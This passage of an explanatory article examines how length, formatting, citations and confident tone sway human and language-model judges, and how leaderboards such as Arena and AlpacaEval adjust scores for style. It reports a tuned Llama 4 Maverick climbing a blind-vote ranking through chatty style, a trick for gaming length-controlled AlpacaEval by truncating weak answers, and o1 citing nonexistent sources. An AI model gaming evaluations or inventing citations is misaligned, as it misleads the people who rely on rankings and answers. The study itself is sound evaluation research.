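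In 25 other pairs, Soumik cut an answer short, so the longer version really was better. All five judges chose the complete version at least 88% of the time. Llama and the two Gemini models could have done this just by favoring length, but GPT-4o and Claude had shown no preference for length, so their choices probably reflected the missing content.

Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions with answers from different models. For each judge, they correlated the difference in length between two answers with the verdict, and none of the 21 correlations exceeded 0.011. They conclude that the preference for long answers reported in 2023 has become much weaker.

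But the same Llama model that strongly favored padding has a correlation of almost zero, so newer models can't be the whole explanation. Norman and colleagues did not hold content fixed, and a judge's preference for length may be hard to detect when answers also differ in quality. The correlations are also oddly small. Longer answers are often more complete, so even an unbiased judge should show some correlation, and with 2,391 comparisons, chance alone would typically produce one of about 0.02. This may be because the study showed each pair in both orders, which would cancel out a length effect unless the analysis reversed lengths and verdicts together. Soumik's test is smaller but measures the effect of padding more directly.

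*The Unreliable Judges* (Alvarez-Arenas, Jimenez-Carretero and colleagues, 2026) compared how 71 human experts and six language-model judges scored clinical answers. The models' scores rose with length and variety of vocabulary, while the experts' scores did not. When the researchers shuffled the answers so that each appeared under a question it had not been written for, long answers kept their high scores and short ones did not.

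A long answer about asthma may be accurate even under a question about diabetes, so a judge could reasonably give it some credit for accuracy. But it can't deserve a high score as an answer, and the short answers were just as irrelevant. Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues also examined a judge's hidden states, the internal values a model computes as it reads, and made targeted changes to them. They conclude that verbosity is a major cause of the judges' preference for AI answers over human ones.

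People seem to notice such mismatches more reliably. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers a suitable output beside one that a model had written for a different request. The crowdworkers rated the misplaced output lower more than 97% of the time. The comparison isn't exact, because the crowdworkers could see both outputs together and the requests were for everyday texts such as product descriptions.

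### How people respond to length

Length can affect human ratings too. In *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* (2024), a study of lawyers' preferences, 75 participants rated two legal documents that the researchers had written to be of similar quality. Thirty-four participants rated the wordier document as more correct, nine favored the brief one, and 32 rated them equally. Each document carried an AI label about half the time, so authorship labels don't explain the gap. However, the study used only one pair of documents, and the longer one may have been slightly better.

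The clinical experts may have ignored length because the answers they read differed more in substance. As with authorship labels, a style cue can probably change more choices when two texts are close in quality.

*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, a comparison from global health, found that each standard deviation of added length multiplied the odds of a higher score by 1.20 for people and GPT-5, 2.57 for Claude and 3.38 for Gemini. If the chance of a higher score starts at 50%, a factor of 1.20 raises it to about 55%, and a factor of 3.38 raises it to about 77%. All the model judges except GPT-5 were too lenient toward irrelevant content but not toward missing information, so a writer who is unsure whether to include a point does better with those judges by including it.

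Length also matters in blind votes by the public. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a ranking based on ordinary chat conversations, in which users occasionally compare two answers without knowing which models wrote them. Answers 2,000 tokens shorter than their rivals won 20% of the time, and those 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that they may have taken the wait as a sign of deeper thought.

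These votes can't show how much of the advantage was deserved, because the longer answers may have contained more useful information. The same is true of the medical rankings by Ansari and colleagues. An answer twice as long placed about 1.3 positions higher out of eight, even after they accounted for which model wrote it. They note that the cause could be added detail, unnecessary words or both.

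### A 290-word reply against a 55-word one

A difference in length can dominate a comparison between human and AI work. In *User evaluation of AI- and human-generated responses in digital health communication*, Schulz, Adämmer and colleagues (2026) asked 224 people in Germany to rate two replies to a question from an online health forum. A physiotherapist wrote one reply, which recommended a back care program in general terms and had about 55 words in two short paragraphs. ChatGPT-4's reply had about 290 words, with three numbered sections, eight bullet points and instructions for specific exercises.

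The AI reply had a median empathy score of 4.4 out of 5, compared with 2.6 for the physiotherapist's. For comprehensibility, the medians were 4.4 and 3.1. Overall, 88.8% of participants tended to rate the AI reply higher.

Length and layout may help explain the AI reply's advantage. It did better on appropriate length for 86.6% of participants and on structure for 77.7%, but on word choice and sentence structure for only 44.2%. Participants also always read the physiotherapist's reply first, so order may have contributed.

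The extra words added useful content. An exercise is more useful to someone with back pain than advice to find a program, and three physiotherapists who assessed the replies gave the AI's a median of 5 for coverage and the human's a 2. The ratings are good evidence that this longer reply suited readers better, but they don't show that ChatGPT-4 is more empathetic than a physiotherapist, or that its reply would still have been rated higher if both had been 55 words long. Schulz and colleagues urge caution for the same reason.

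Asking each author for both a short and a long reply would separate the two effects. If the AI's lead disappeared when the lengths matched, length and the detail it allows would explain most of the result. The manager could similarly set a two-page limit before anyone starts writing.

### Formatting

Headings, lists and bold text help people find information, so they are a fair sign of quality in a document that readers will consult or scan. They can also suggest that the material is well organized, but this is less certain because a chatbot can just as easily put headings on a muddled argument.

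Soumik also tested formatting by pairing plain prose with the same content in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, lists and bold text. Averaged over both orders of presentation, the preference for Markdown was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B. Only GPT-4o, at 0.10, came close to treating the versions equally. Claude had not favored padding but strongly favored Markdown, so a judge that does not favor one style cue may still favor another.

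A preference for Markdown would be less worrying if people shared it. Two human annotators looked at 30 of the pairs and preferred the formatted version 57% of the time on average. On the same pairs, GPT-4o preferred it 53% of the time and the other four judges 73% to 97%. With only 60 human choices, the true share could be anywhere from about 44% to 70%, even if the choices were independent. That whole range is below the rates for the other four judges, so those four probably gave formatting more weight than the annotators did.

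*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) describes a bias in which a judge prefers attractive formatting even when the content is incorrect. This is more serious than a strong preference between otherwise identical texts, which does little harm if it disappears as soon as one text is wrong. To build the benchmark, the researchers make controlled changes to answers from a large set of human-rated responses. For every bias except length itself, they first select pairs in a way that controls for length, because a preference for the longer answer could otherwise look like a preference for the better-formatted one.

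The effect of formatting can also depend on the length of the answer. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) shows a judge two copies of the same correct answer, one with a bullet point in front, and asks which is more faithful. The paper warns that the result depends on the answer's length. A bullet is a large part of a five-word answer and a tiny part of a page, so a bias measured on short answers may not apply to a briefing. The test also shows the copies in a fixed order, so a preference for one position can inflate or hide the bullet's effect.

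Evidence from human raters is mostly less controlled. In Scale AI's votes, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did not consistently format their answers in Markdown, and they tended to rank lower than models that did. The difference was easy to see because the chat window displayed Markdown as headings and lists. The models also differed in many other ways, but o3 and o4-mini both gained points when Scale AI adjusted for formatting.

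### Llama 4 Maverick in Chatbot Arena

A case from April 2025 shows how much presentation may matter in anonymous votes. When Meta released its model Llama 4 Maverick, it advertised a second-place score on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare two unlabeled answers and vote for the better one. The score belonged to an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation. Its answers were long and chatty, with many emoji.

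Meta had released a different version to the public. When LMArena, which operates Chatbot Arena, added that version to the site, it ranked about 32nd. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the first model had been customized to appeal to voters. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and reported that style and tone were an important factor.

Voters didn't see the model's name until after they had voted, so its reputation can't easily explain the result. Hiding the name didn't reduce the appeal of a cheerful tone and emoji. However, the two versions may also have differed in how well they answered questions, so this was not a controlled experiment. A standard version of Llama 4 Maverick later came 12th of 13 models in Scale AI's blind votes. This fits the lower ranking, although the other models and the voters were different.

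The customized version also shows why a style bias can grow once developers know about it. If voters reward a feature that is easy to add, a developer can climb the ranking without improving the model's answers, and the bias then favors the developers who have adapted to it most.

### Citations

Citations are more substantive than bold text because readers can use them to check a claim. But a citation supports a claim only if the source exists and contains the evidence. Readers who see a journal name and a year may feel reassured without opening the article, in which case the citation works like a style cue.

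In Ben Shitrit and colleagues' study, hospital physicians were no less satisfied with o1's answers even though most of the sources it cited did not exist. The answers also differed in other ways, so we can't tell from the study whether the false citations raised satisfaction or the physicians ignored them.

Language-model judges can face the same problem when researchers don't let them look up sources. Two of the five criteria in Ansari and colleagues' medical rubric were the authority of an answer's sources and how easy the answer was to verify. The prompt told judges to score each answer using only the question and the answers provided. A judge's training data might include a famous trial, but the judge couldn't look up an unfamiliar one. An invented reference to a respected journal could therefore earn points on both criteria.

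A cleaner test would keep an answer's text fixed and give it real citations that support its claims, real citations that don't, or none. If evaluators rated the first two versions equally and both above the third, they would be responding to the presence of citations rather than to what the sources contain.

### Confident tone

People who know a subject often speak about it confidently, so tone can be useful evidence. It is most useful when a writer is definite about well-supported claims and cautious about doubtful ones, because readers can then use the hedges to decide which claims to check. Tone is uninformative when the writer sounds equally sure of everything.

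In 2023, Hosking and colleagues tested how confident tone and complex language affect ratings by adding hidden instructions to the requests they gave five language models. One instruction told the model to answer "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and another told it to be cautious and uncertain. A third asked for complex, technical language, and a fourth asked for short words suitable for a child. The requests were for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to advice.

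One group of crowdworkers rated the overall quality of the outputs, a second marked errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex the outputs were. The instructions could also have changed how many errors the models made, so the researchers checked a sample of 300 outputs themselves. The table shows the share of outputs with a factual error, excluding refusals to answer.

| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers reported an error | Researchers found an error | Reported share as a percentage of found share |
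|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 24% |

Crowdworkers reported about a third as many errors in assertive outputs as in cautious ones, although the researchers found about twice as many. The crowdworkers misjudged this even though their instructions asked them to check facts on Google or Wikipedia. The complexity of an output had little effect on how many factual errors they reported.

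The last column only roughly shows how many errors the crowdworkers caught, because some of their reports may have been false alarms. The researchers also sampled only about 60 outputs per instruction, so their percentages have a margin of error of roughly 10 points. The true error rates for assertive and cautious outputs may therefore be closer than they look. Even if they were equal, the crowdworkers would still have missed more errors in the assertive outputs.

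The experiment did not hold content strictly fixed. When someone asked how to make sloe gin, for example, one model's assertive version gave a recipe, while the cautious version said it knew little about sloe gin and described ordinary gin instead. Cautious outputs also tended to be shorter and make fewer claims. The researchers made up for much of this by comparing what the crowdworkers reported with what was actually wrong in each type of output. But the researchers knew what they were testing, and they describe their judgments as not strictly unbiased.

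Tone may have affected ratings partly by changing evaluators' general impression of the text. When Hosking and colleagues paired an output with the wrong request, crowdworkers reported more factual errors in it, even though the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. They seem to have expected mistakes because they had already decided the output was bad. A confident tone could have the opposite effect and make mistakes seem unlikely.

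Assertiveness and overall quality ratings were strongly correlated (0.68). This doesn't show that assertiveness raises ratings, because better answers may also sound more assertive. In a more direct test with language models, Tripathi and colleagues found that rewriting a response to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering often changed a judge's preference.

### Hedges and explanations

A hedge is harder to treat as pure style than a heading is, because it changes what a sentence claims. "Leaving the contract early probably costs about $20,000" is needlessly vague if the contract states the figure, but "leaving the contract early costs $20,000" overstates the certainty if the figure depends on a disputed clause. An evaluator has to know how strong the evidence is to judge which tone is right.

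Language-model judges may penalize caution more than experts do. *Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases* compared model judges with clinicians and used a GPT-4 judge, which had reference answers, to illustrate the typical mistakes. The judge gave high accuracy scores to some well-structured answers that contained clinically important errors, for instance about how a disease is inherited. It also marked down cautious or imperfect wording more heavily than the clinicians did.

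These observations come from individual cases, so they don't show how often each mistake occurred or whether tone caused it. They also involve an older model. But in a comparison, the two mistakes together could let a neat answer that gets the inheritance pattern wrong beat a careful answer that gets it right. The reference answers evidently did not prevent these mistakes.

Explanations can increase trust in a similar way. A good explanation lets a reader follow the reasoning and find the step that fails, but a fluent one can also make a wrong conclusion feel familiar and well supported. Hosking and colleagues cite 2023 work by Chenglei Si and others in which language-model explanations helped people judge whether claims were true, except when the explanations were convincing but wrong. In those cases, people relied on them too much.

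Samia Kabir and colleagues compared ChatGPT's answers to programming questions with human answers. Participants preferred ChatGPT's answers 39% of the time, although 52% of its answers contained errors. Kabir and colleagues attributed this preference to ChatGPT's wordy and chatty style. Participants still chose the human answers more often, so style did not outweigh every other factor.

The manager faces the same difficulty if the AI briefing clearly explains how the exit cost was calculated. Suppose it multiplies the monthly fee by three, but the contract requires six months' fees. The arithmetic is correct and easy to follow, which may make her more confident in the total. Her confidence would be justified only if she had also checked the number of months against the contract.

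## Adjusting scores for length and style

If the manager knows that she tends to favor briefings with headings, she can take a point off any briefing that has them. Operators of public leaderboards make the same kind of correction statistically, using the votes to estimate how much to take off.

### From votes to a ranking

Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, turns its visitors' blind votes into a ranking. Simply counting wins would be unfair, because some models face stronger opponents than others. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that gives each competitor a strength, β, and assumes that only the difference in strength matters:

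$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B)}}$$

Suppose model A beats model B in 60 of 100 votes. The odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the strengths that fit this result differ by the natural logarithm of 1.5, about 0.405. Leaderboards usually multiply strengths by about 174, so a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. On that scale, A leads B by 70 points.

The formula also predicts results for models that have never been compared directly. If B beats C with odds of 2 to 1, A should beat C with odds of 1.5 × 2 = 3 to 1, or 75% of the time. Real votes are never this consistent, so a computer uses logistic regression to find the strengths that make the full set of votes most probable.

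The formula does not include the reason for a vote. If A wins 60% of the time because its answers are longer, its strength rises just as it would if they were more accurate.

### Adding length and formatting

In August 2024, the research group that then ran the website added style to the formula. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes four features: the length of an answer in tokens and its numbers of headers, list items and bold passages. For length, the calculation starts with a normalized difference:

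$$\frac{\text{length}_A - \text{length}_B}{\text{length}_A + \text{length}_B}$$

Dividing the difference in length by the combined length makes a 20-token gap count for much more when both answers are short. The result is 20/1,020, or 0.02, for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, and 20/60, or 0.33, for answers of 20 and 40 tokens. The other three features use the same formula.

Each vote then becomes one row of data. The row contains 1 for the model on the left, −1 for the model on the right, 0 for every other model, and the four style differences. The analyst divides each style difference by its standard deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies between votes, so that the four are on a common scale. The regression estimates the models' strengths and the effects of style together:

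$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\left(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma_1 z_{\text{length}} + \gamma_2 z_{\text{headers}} + \gamma_3 z_{\text{lists}} + \gamma_4 z_{\text{bold}}\right)$$

Here σ(*x*) is 1/(1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>), the *z* terms are the rescaled style differences, and each γ measures how strongly a style feature is associated with winning. The adjusted leaderboard shows only the β values, which predict how people would vote if both answers had the same length and formatting.

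In April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, published coefficients of 0.238 for length, 0.029 for headers, 0.020 for lists and 0.014 for bold text. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RSI Arena*, who built a smaller arena with the same method, confirm that such coefficients multiply standardized differences. For two equally strong models, a length advantage of one standard deviation therefore gives

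$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.238}} = \frac{1}{1.788} \approx 0.559$$

An answer with a length advantage of one standard deviation wins about 56% of the time instead of 50%. An advantage of one standard deviation in each of headers, lists and bold text would raise the chance only to 51.6%. How much extra length makes up one standard deviation depends on the votes. If the standard deviation of the normalized length difference were 0.3, for example, one answer would need to be about 1.9 times as long as the other.

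If model A won 60% of its comparisons with model B, and its answers were one standard deviation longer, length accounts for 0.238 of its 0.405 lead in log-odds. The remaining 0.167 corresponds to a 54% chance of winning, which reduces A's lead from 70 Elo points to 29.

### Which models rose and fell

The 2024 adjustment moved some well-known models several places. Models with statistically similar scores shared a rank at the time, so several were tied for sixth before the adjustment.

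| Model | Original rank | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

The two small models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, fell below most of the larger models. With both adjustments, Llama 3.1 405B stayed in sixth place overall and rose only from fourth to third on difficult prompts, although LMSYS announced that it had risen substantially.

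Length had by far the largest coefficient, yet adjusting for formatting alone moved Claude 3 Opus further than adjusting for length alone. Long answers tend to contain more lists and headings, so when a regression omits length, the formatting coefficients include some of length's effect. The coefficient for lists fell from 0.111 in the regression with only formatting to 0.031 when length was added, and neither number measures the effect of adding a list to an answer.

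### Adjusting for tone

Meta's customized, experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick had appealed to voters with a cheerful tone and emoji, which the four original features did not measure. Chen and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash classify the tone of each model's responses on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive, then added tone and the number of emoji to the regression. After this adjustment, Grok 3 and the experimental Maverick fell, while the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose.

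The coefficient was 0.029 for a very positive tone, −0.026 for a neutral one and −0.043 for a negative one. For emoji it was −0.004, so emoji didn't seem to help once the regression accounted for the other features. All of these are small next to the 0.238 for length. The effect of tone looks larger in the raw votes, where very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but raw win rates also reflect the length of the answers and the strength of the models that wrote them.

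Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time and beat merely negative ones 65% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest that some visitors had asked for insults, with prompts like "Roast me". An adjustment for tone would count the harshness as style, even though these visitors had requested it.

### Arena's procedure in 2026

Style control has been the default view of Arena's leaderboard since May 2025, according to Huang and colleagues. They reproduced it with the original four features and did not adjust for tone. Outsiders can use *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's published ranking code, to run the same calculation on the data the company releases.

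Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records several later changes. Since July 2025, the calculation has given less weight to frequent pairings so that popular models don't dominate. Arena also discards conversations in which a visitor tries to identify a model, for instance by asking its name. These made up less than 4% of votes. In August 2025, the company returned its search leaderboard to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model because style affected votes on search answers differently.

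In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from a new setting, where it turns some chats with one model into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. Voters there favored the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model used earlier in the chat. Arena added a term to the regression to correct for each bias, and its operators can do the same for any other influence they notice and can measure.

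Coefficients from one group of voters may not suit another. Huang and colleagues ran two rounds of blind voting on small models that AI agents had trained, with about 800 usable votes in the first round and 1,100 in the second.

| Feature | Arena, 2024 | Arena, 2025 | Huang and colleagues, round 1 | Huang and colleagues, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 | 0.169 | 0.394 |
| List items | 0.031 | 0.020 | 0.294 | 0.222 |
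| Headers | 0.024 | 0.029 | −0.007 | 0.117 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.014 | 0.223 | −0.007 |

Arena's coefficients hardly changed in a year, but those in the smaller study are much less certain. The 95% interval for its first-round length coefficient runs from −0.04 to 0.37, so part of the change between rounds is probably chance. The adjustment still affected the main result. NVIDIA's own version of the model led the best agent-trained one by 1,182 points to 1,161 before the adjustment, and the two were about level after it, at 1,094 and 1,095.

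### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

A regression can also correct the verdicts of a language-model judge. In AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo judges a model's answers to 805 requests against a fixed set of baseline answers, also written by GPT-4 Turbo. The score is the model's win rate. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) used a regression to predict what this win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's.

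Their regression predicts the judge's verdict on each request from three terms:

$$P(\text{model beats baseline}) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi \tanh(\Delta / s)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{\psi\, d_x}_{\text{request}}\Big)$$

The first term is the model's general strength compared with the baseline. In the second, Δ is the difference in length and *s* is its standard deviation. Because tanh levels off, a very large difference has little more effect than a large one. The third term accounts for the difficulty of the request, *d*<sub>x</sub>, since a model may do better on some kinds of request than others.

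After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero, recalculate the probability for every request and take the average. Suppose that for one request the model and request terms add up to −0.4 and the length term is +0.6. The predicted chance of winning is σ(0.2), or 55%. Without the length term it is σ(−0.4), or 40%. Arena estimates one length coefficient for all models, while this method estimates a separate coefficient, φ, for each model.

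To test the correction, the researchers asked the same models for concise, ordinary and detailed answers. Under the original scoring, one version of GPT-4 had a win rate of 22.9% with concise answers and 64.3% with detailed ones. Under the new scoring, its win rates were 41.9% and 51.6%. The concise answers may have deserved to lose some votes, because leaving things out can make an answer less useful.

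The correction also brought AlpacaEval's ranking closer to Chatbot Arena's. For the 38 models on both, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 means an identical order. The improvement was not quite statistically significant by the usual standard (*p* = 0.07). Chatbot Arena also had no style control when the paper appeared, so its ranking included the voters' own taste for length. The closer match suggests that the correction removed a preference for length that was stronger in the judge than in people, but it doesn't show that either ranking measured substance.

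Dubois and colleagues also found that someone can cheat the length-controlled scoring by cutting most of a model's answers down to a few characters and leaving only the good ones whole. Almost every loss then comes with a very short answer, so the regression attributes the losses to length and predicts a high win rate at equal length. When they did this to GPT-4's answers, the shortened set scored 3.7% under the original scoring but 25.9% under the length-controlled scoring. Penalizing large length coefficients reduced the second figure to 12.2%.

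Arena-Hard-v2, which also uses language-model judges, makes a similar correction by including a length term in a Bradley-Terry regression. In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026), this adjustment lowered one small model's score on hard prompts from 20.4 to 17.3.

### When the extra length is useful

The main objection to all these adjustments is that a longer answer may win because it contains more. Suppose two AI systems, A and B, write briefings like the manager's, and 200 people each vote on one pair. These are the results:

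| Length of the briefings | Votes | Votes for A |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 100 | 50 |
| A's is longer by one standard deviation | 100 | 60 |

Without an adjustment, A wins 110 of the 200 votes, or 55%, and leads by 35 Elo points. A regression with a length term fits these results exactly. A and B are equally strong on the pairs of equal length, so A's adjusted lead is zero, and the length coefficient must be ln(60/40), or 0.405, to fit the other pairs.

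Now suppose that A's extra page only repeats the summary in different words, and some voters chose A because it looked thorough. The two systems are then equally useful, so the adjusted tie is correct and the 35-point lead was due to bias.

Alternatively, suppose the extra page explains the cost of leaving the contract early, which the manager needs to know before deciding. Those voters chose A because its briefing was more complete, so its 35-point lead reflected real quality, and the adjustment removed credit for it.

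The regression uses only the models' names, the lengths and the votes, which are the same in both cases, so the adjusted scores must be the same too. A million votes in the same proportions would give the same coefficient with a smaller margin of error. Someone has to read the extra page to find out which case is true.

The regression offers some protection because it estimates each model's strength separately, so a model that is always better and always wordier doesn't inflate the length coefficient just by being better. The coefficient depends on how the results between two models change with the gap in length between their answers. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), a study of French votes, found that a one-standard-deviation advantage in bold text went with 29% higher odds of winning when the regression ignored which model wrote each answer. The figure fell to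 11% when the regression included the models.

But quality also varies between answers by the same model. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where a step-by-step explanation can make an answer both longer and better. The length coefficient includes this kind of quality, so the adjustment removes credit for it from the score of every model that writes long answers. The adjustment can also remove too little. If models ramble when they don't know the answer, their longer answers will often be worse, which hides part of the voters' preference for longer answers.

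### Evidence from real rankings

The French votes come from Compar:IA, a government-backed website similar to Arena. Zilinskas and colleagues analyzed about 137,000 of them, covering 116 models. Adjusting for formatting moved Mistral Large from 3rd place to 24th and GPT-5.3 from 45th to 27th. The website's live leaderboard also adjusts for length, and in July 2026 the combined adjustment moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st.

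A jump of 46 places looks like the correction of an obvious mistake only to someone who already believes that GPT-5.3 is the best model. Zilinskas and colleagues therefore compared the rankings before and after the formatting adjustment with seven tests of ability that don't rely on votes. The adjusted ranking correlated slightly less with all seven. For the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, the correlation fell from 0.717 to 0.703. None of the changes was statistically significant, and the index didn't cover GPT-5.3. The adjusted ranking may still better measure what these voters wanted from a chatbot, but the comparison provides no evidence that it better measures ability.

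Length mattered much more when answers were short. Among answers below the median length, a one-standard-deviation advantage in length went with 45% higher odds of winning, compared with 6% among longer ones. This may be because the first few paragraphs add needed information and later ones mostly add detail, or because voters notice an extra paragraph more easily in a short answer. Hu et al. (2025) offer some support for the first explanation in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*. In their experiments with language-model judges, length affected verdicts by changing the amount of information in an answer.

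In the study by Huang and colleagues, one model's gain is hard to interpret even after adjustment for style. After the first round of voting, an agent retrained its model using the votes, and the model's median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508. Its style-adjusted rating rose from 207 points below NVIDIA's version to 35 points below. With a perfect adjustment, padding alone could not have produced this gain. The ratings are consistent with three explanations: the longer answers were more complete, the retraining improved them in other ways, or the adjustment removed too little of the effect of length.

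Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side. If a model ranks highly in both, its position doesn't depend on whether length and formatting count as quality. If its two ranks are far apart, a reader choosing a model should read some of its answers.

### Cues missing from the regression

An adjustment can remove only the effects of features that someone has measured. If A always sounds more confident than B, and confidence adds 0.2 to the log-odds of winning, a regression without a term for confidence will add that 0.2 to A's estimated strength. This gives A a lead of about 35 Elo points, which equalizing length and formatting won't reduce. If confident answers also tend to be long, the length coefficient will absorb part of the effect, and concise but confident models will keep an advantage.

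The French data suggest that such omissions can matter. Zilinskas and colleagues measured vocabulary variety, which none of Arena's four features captures, as the share of different words in each stretch of 50 words. A one-standard-deviation advantage in variety was associated with 17% higher odds of winning, compared with 8% for length in the same regression.

Adjusting for every measurable feature is also risky. A varied vocabulary may be a matter of style, but it may also reflect precise technical terms, and adjusting for it would then penalize precision. When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted for length, formatting and language together, 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten places, and the correlation with the Epoch index fell to 0.635.

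A model's rank can also depend on which features the scores are adjusted for. When Scale AI adjusted only for the time answers took to load, the version of Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking fell from 2nd place to 7th. When Scale AI also adjusted for length and formatting, the model came 3rd.

### What a randomized test would settle

Researchers could avoid much of this uncertainty by controlling style themselves. They could prepare two versions of an answer with the same sentences, one in plain paragraphs and one with headings, and choose at random which version each voter sees beside a rival's answer. Because the headings are assigned at random, they can't be correlated with better content or an unmeasured cue, so any difference in the win rate beyond chance is an effect of the headings. Soumik's pairs of padded and formatted answers were a small test of this kind for language-model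 judges, but a leaderboard based on human votes needs a test with its own voters.

Testing the effect of length requires a more elaborate design, because researchers have to vary length and content separately. They could write the manager's briefing with and without the exit cost, and produce a short and a padded version of each. If voters favored the padded versions with or without the exit cost, they would be responding to length, but if they favored only the versions with the exit cost, they would be responding to content.

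The test result could replace the coefficient from ordinary votes. Suppose the test showed that padding an answer by one standard deviation adds 0.10 to the log-odds of winning, while the regression on ordinary votes gives 0.238. If a model's answers are typically longer than its rivals' by that amount, the usual adjustment removes 41 points from its score. Only 17 of those points would be due to padding, so the leaderboard could restore the other 24. Some of those 24 might still come from other cues that tend to accompany length, such as confidence, but researchers could test these in the same way.

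Keeping the content fixed is difficult. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), the longer of two outputs was also the one built to be better in 99.3% of the original pairs. The researchers regenerated outputs with the lengths reversed and asked the same people to judge again. They concede that this can't separate a bias toward length from real differences in quality, because a model may add or remove useful analysis when it rewrites a text to a different length.

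LMSYS said in 2024 that it planned randomized trials of length and formatting. Two years later, Zilinskas and colleagues still describe an experiment with fixed content as the way to find out what style adjustments remove. Even after a perfect experiment, the people who run the leaderboard would have to decide whether to count a chatbot's appeal in its ranking. A textbook chapter from the technical publisher Manning argues that if training makes a chatbot more fun to use, its users have gained something valuable. Someone choosing a chatbot for conversation may want a ranking that includes this appeal, while the manager may prefer one that leaves it out.

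## Rewriting outputs to remove style cues

An editor can remove style cues, such as extra headings or a confident tone, before evaluators see the outputs. Leaderboard operators instead adjust the scores after people have voted. Putting all outputs into one common style while trying to preserve their content is called style normalization. Edits range from deleting a filename to having a language model reword every sentence. Heavier edits hide more, but they also give the editor more chances to change the content.

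### Filenames, templates and formats

The lightest edit scrambles the metadata and leaves the text unchanged. Popov suggested scrambling all metadata before an evaluation after finding that filenames changed judges' scores. Judges may still react to an uninformative filename, but they would judge every file under the same conditions. Popov notes that invisible watermarks, typical AI phrases, em dashes and sentence rhythm would remain.

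Text left over from the writing process can reveal who wrote an output, just as a filename can. In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) asked GPT-5 which of two programs the model Codestral had written. Codestral had left a stray one-line formatting marker in 79 of its 257 answers. GPT-5 was right 72.2% of the time when the marker was there and 50.0% of the time, which is chance, when it wasn't. Deleting the marker would therefore have removed the only clue GPT-5 seemed to use.

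Unlike rewriting, a template standardizes how proposals are organized before they are written. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, compared research proposals by 49 experts with proposals by an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each expert chose one of seven topics, and the system wrote a proposal on the same topic. The experts and the system received the same instructions, worked example and template, which had a title and six sections: problem, motivation, method, experiment plan, test cases and fallback plan.

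Even with the template, the experts' proposals averaged 902 words and the AI system's 1,186. A word limit would have reduced that difference. It works best if writers know about it from the start, because then they decide what to leave out, rather than an editor who shortens the finished proposal.

Another step is to put all text in one format. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) applies the same fixed rules to human-written abstracts and AI rewrites, for example turning superscript digits into ordinary ones. Cleaning up only the AI texts would mark them as AI. Some of the rewrites also opened with a line such as "Here is a rewritten version:", which would immediately identify them as AI.

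Code allows much heavier editing by fixed rules, because tests can confirm that a program still works. Barkhordar and Thapa collected solutions to 257 short Python problems. They deleted comments, explanatory notes and type annotations, renamed local variables to v0, v1 and so on, and gave all the code the same layout. For the five main models, every solution that had passed its tests still passed.

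Before the edit, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose its own solution over DeepSeek-V3's in 75.2% of pairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Claude's in 63.4% of the same pairs, so Claude favored itself by 11.8 percentage points compared with an outside judge. After the edit, Claude chose its own solution in 47.8% of pairs and Gemini chose Claude's in 48.9%, a difference of −1.1 points. Much of the original bias seems to have been a preference for documented code, because Claude also tended to choose the documented solution when it had written neither.

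The edited code was still not anonymous. A classifier trained to tell the models apart identified the author in 93% to 96% of the pairs that included GPT-5, and in 58% to 83% of the others. After the edit, the two solutions were identical in 72 of the Claude and DeepSeek pairs, which left 184 pairs to compare, too few to rule out a remaining bias of several points.

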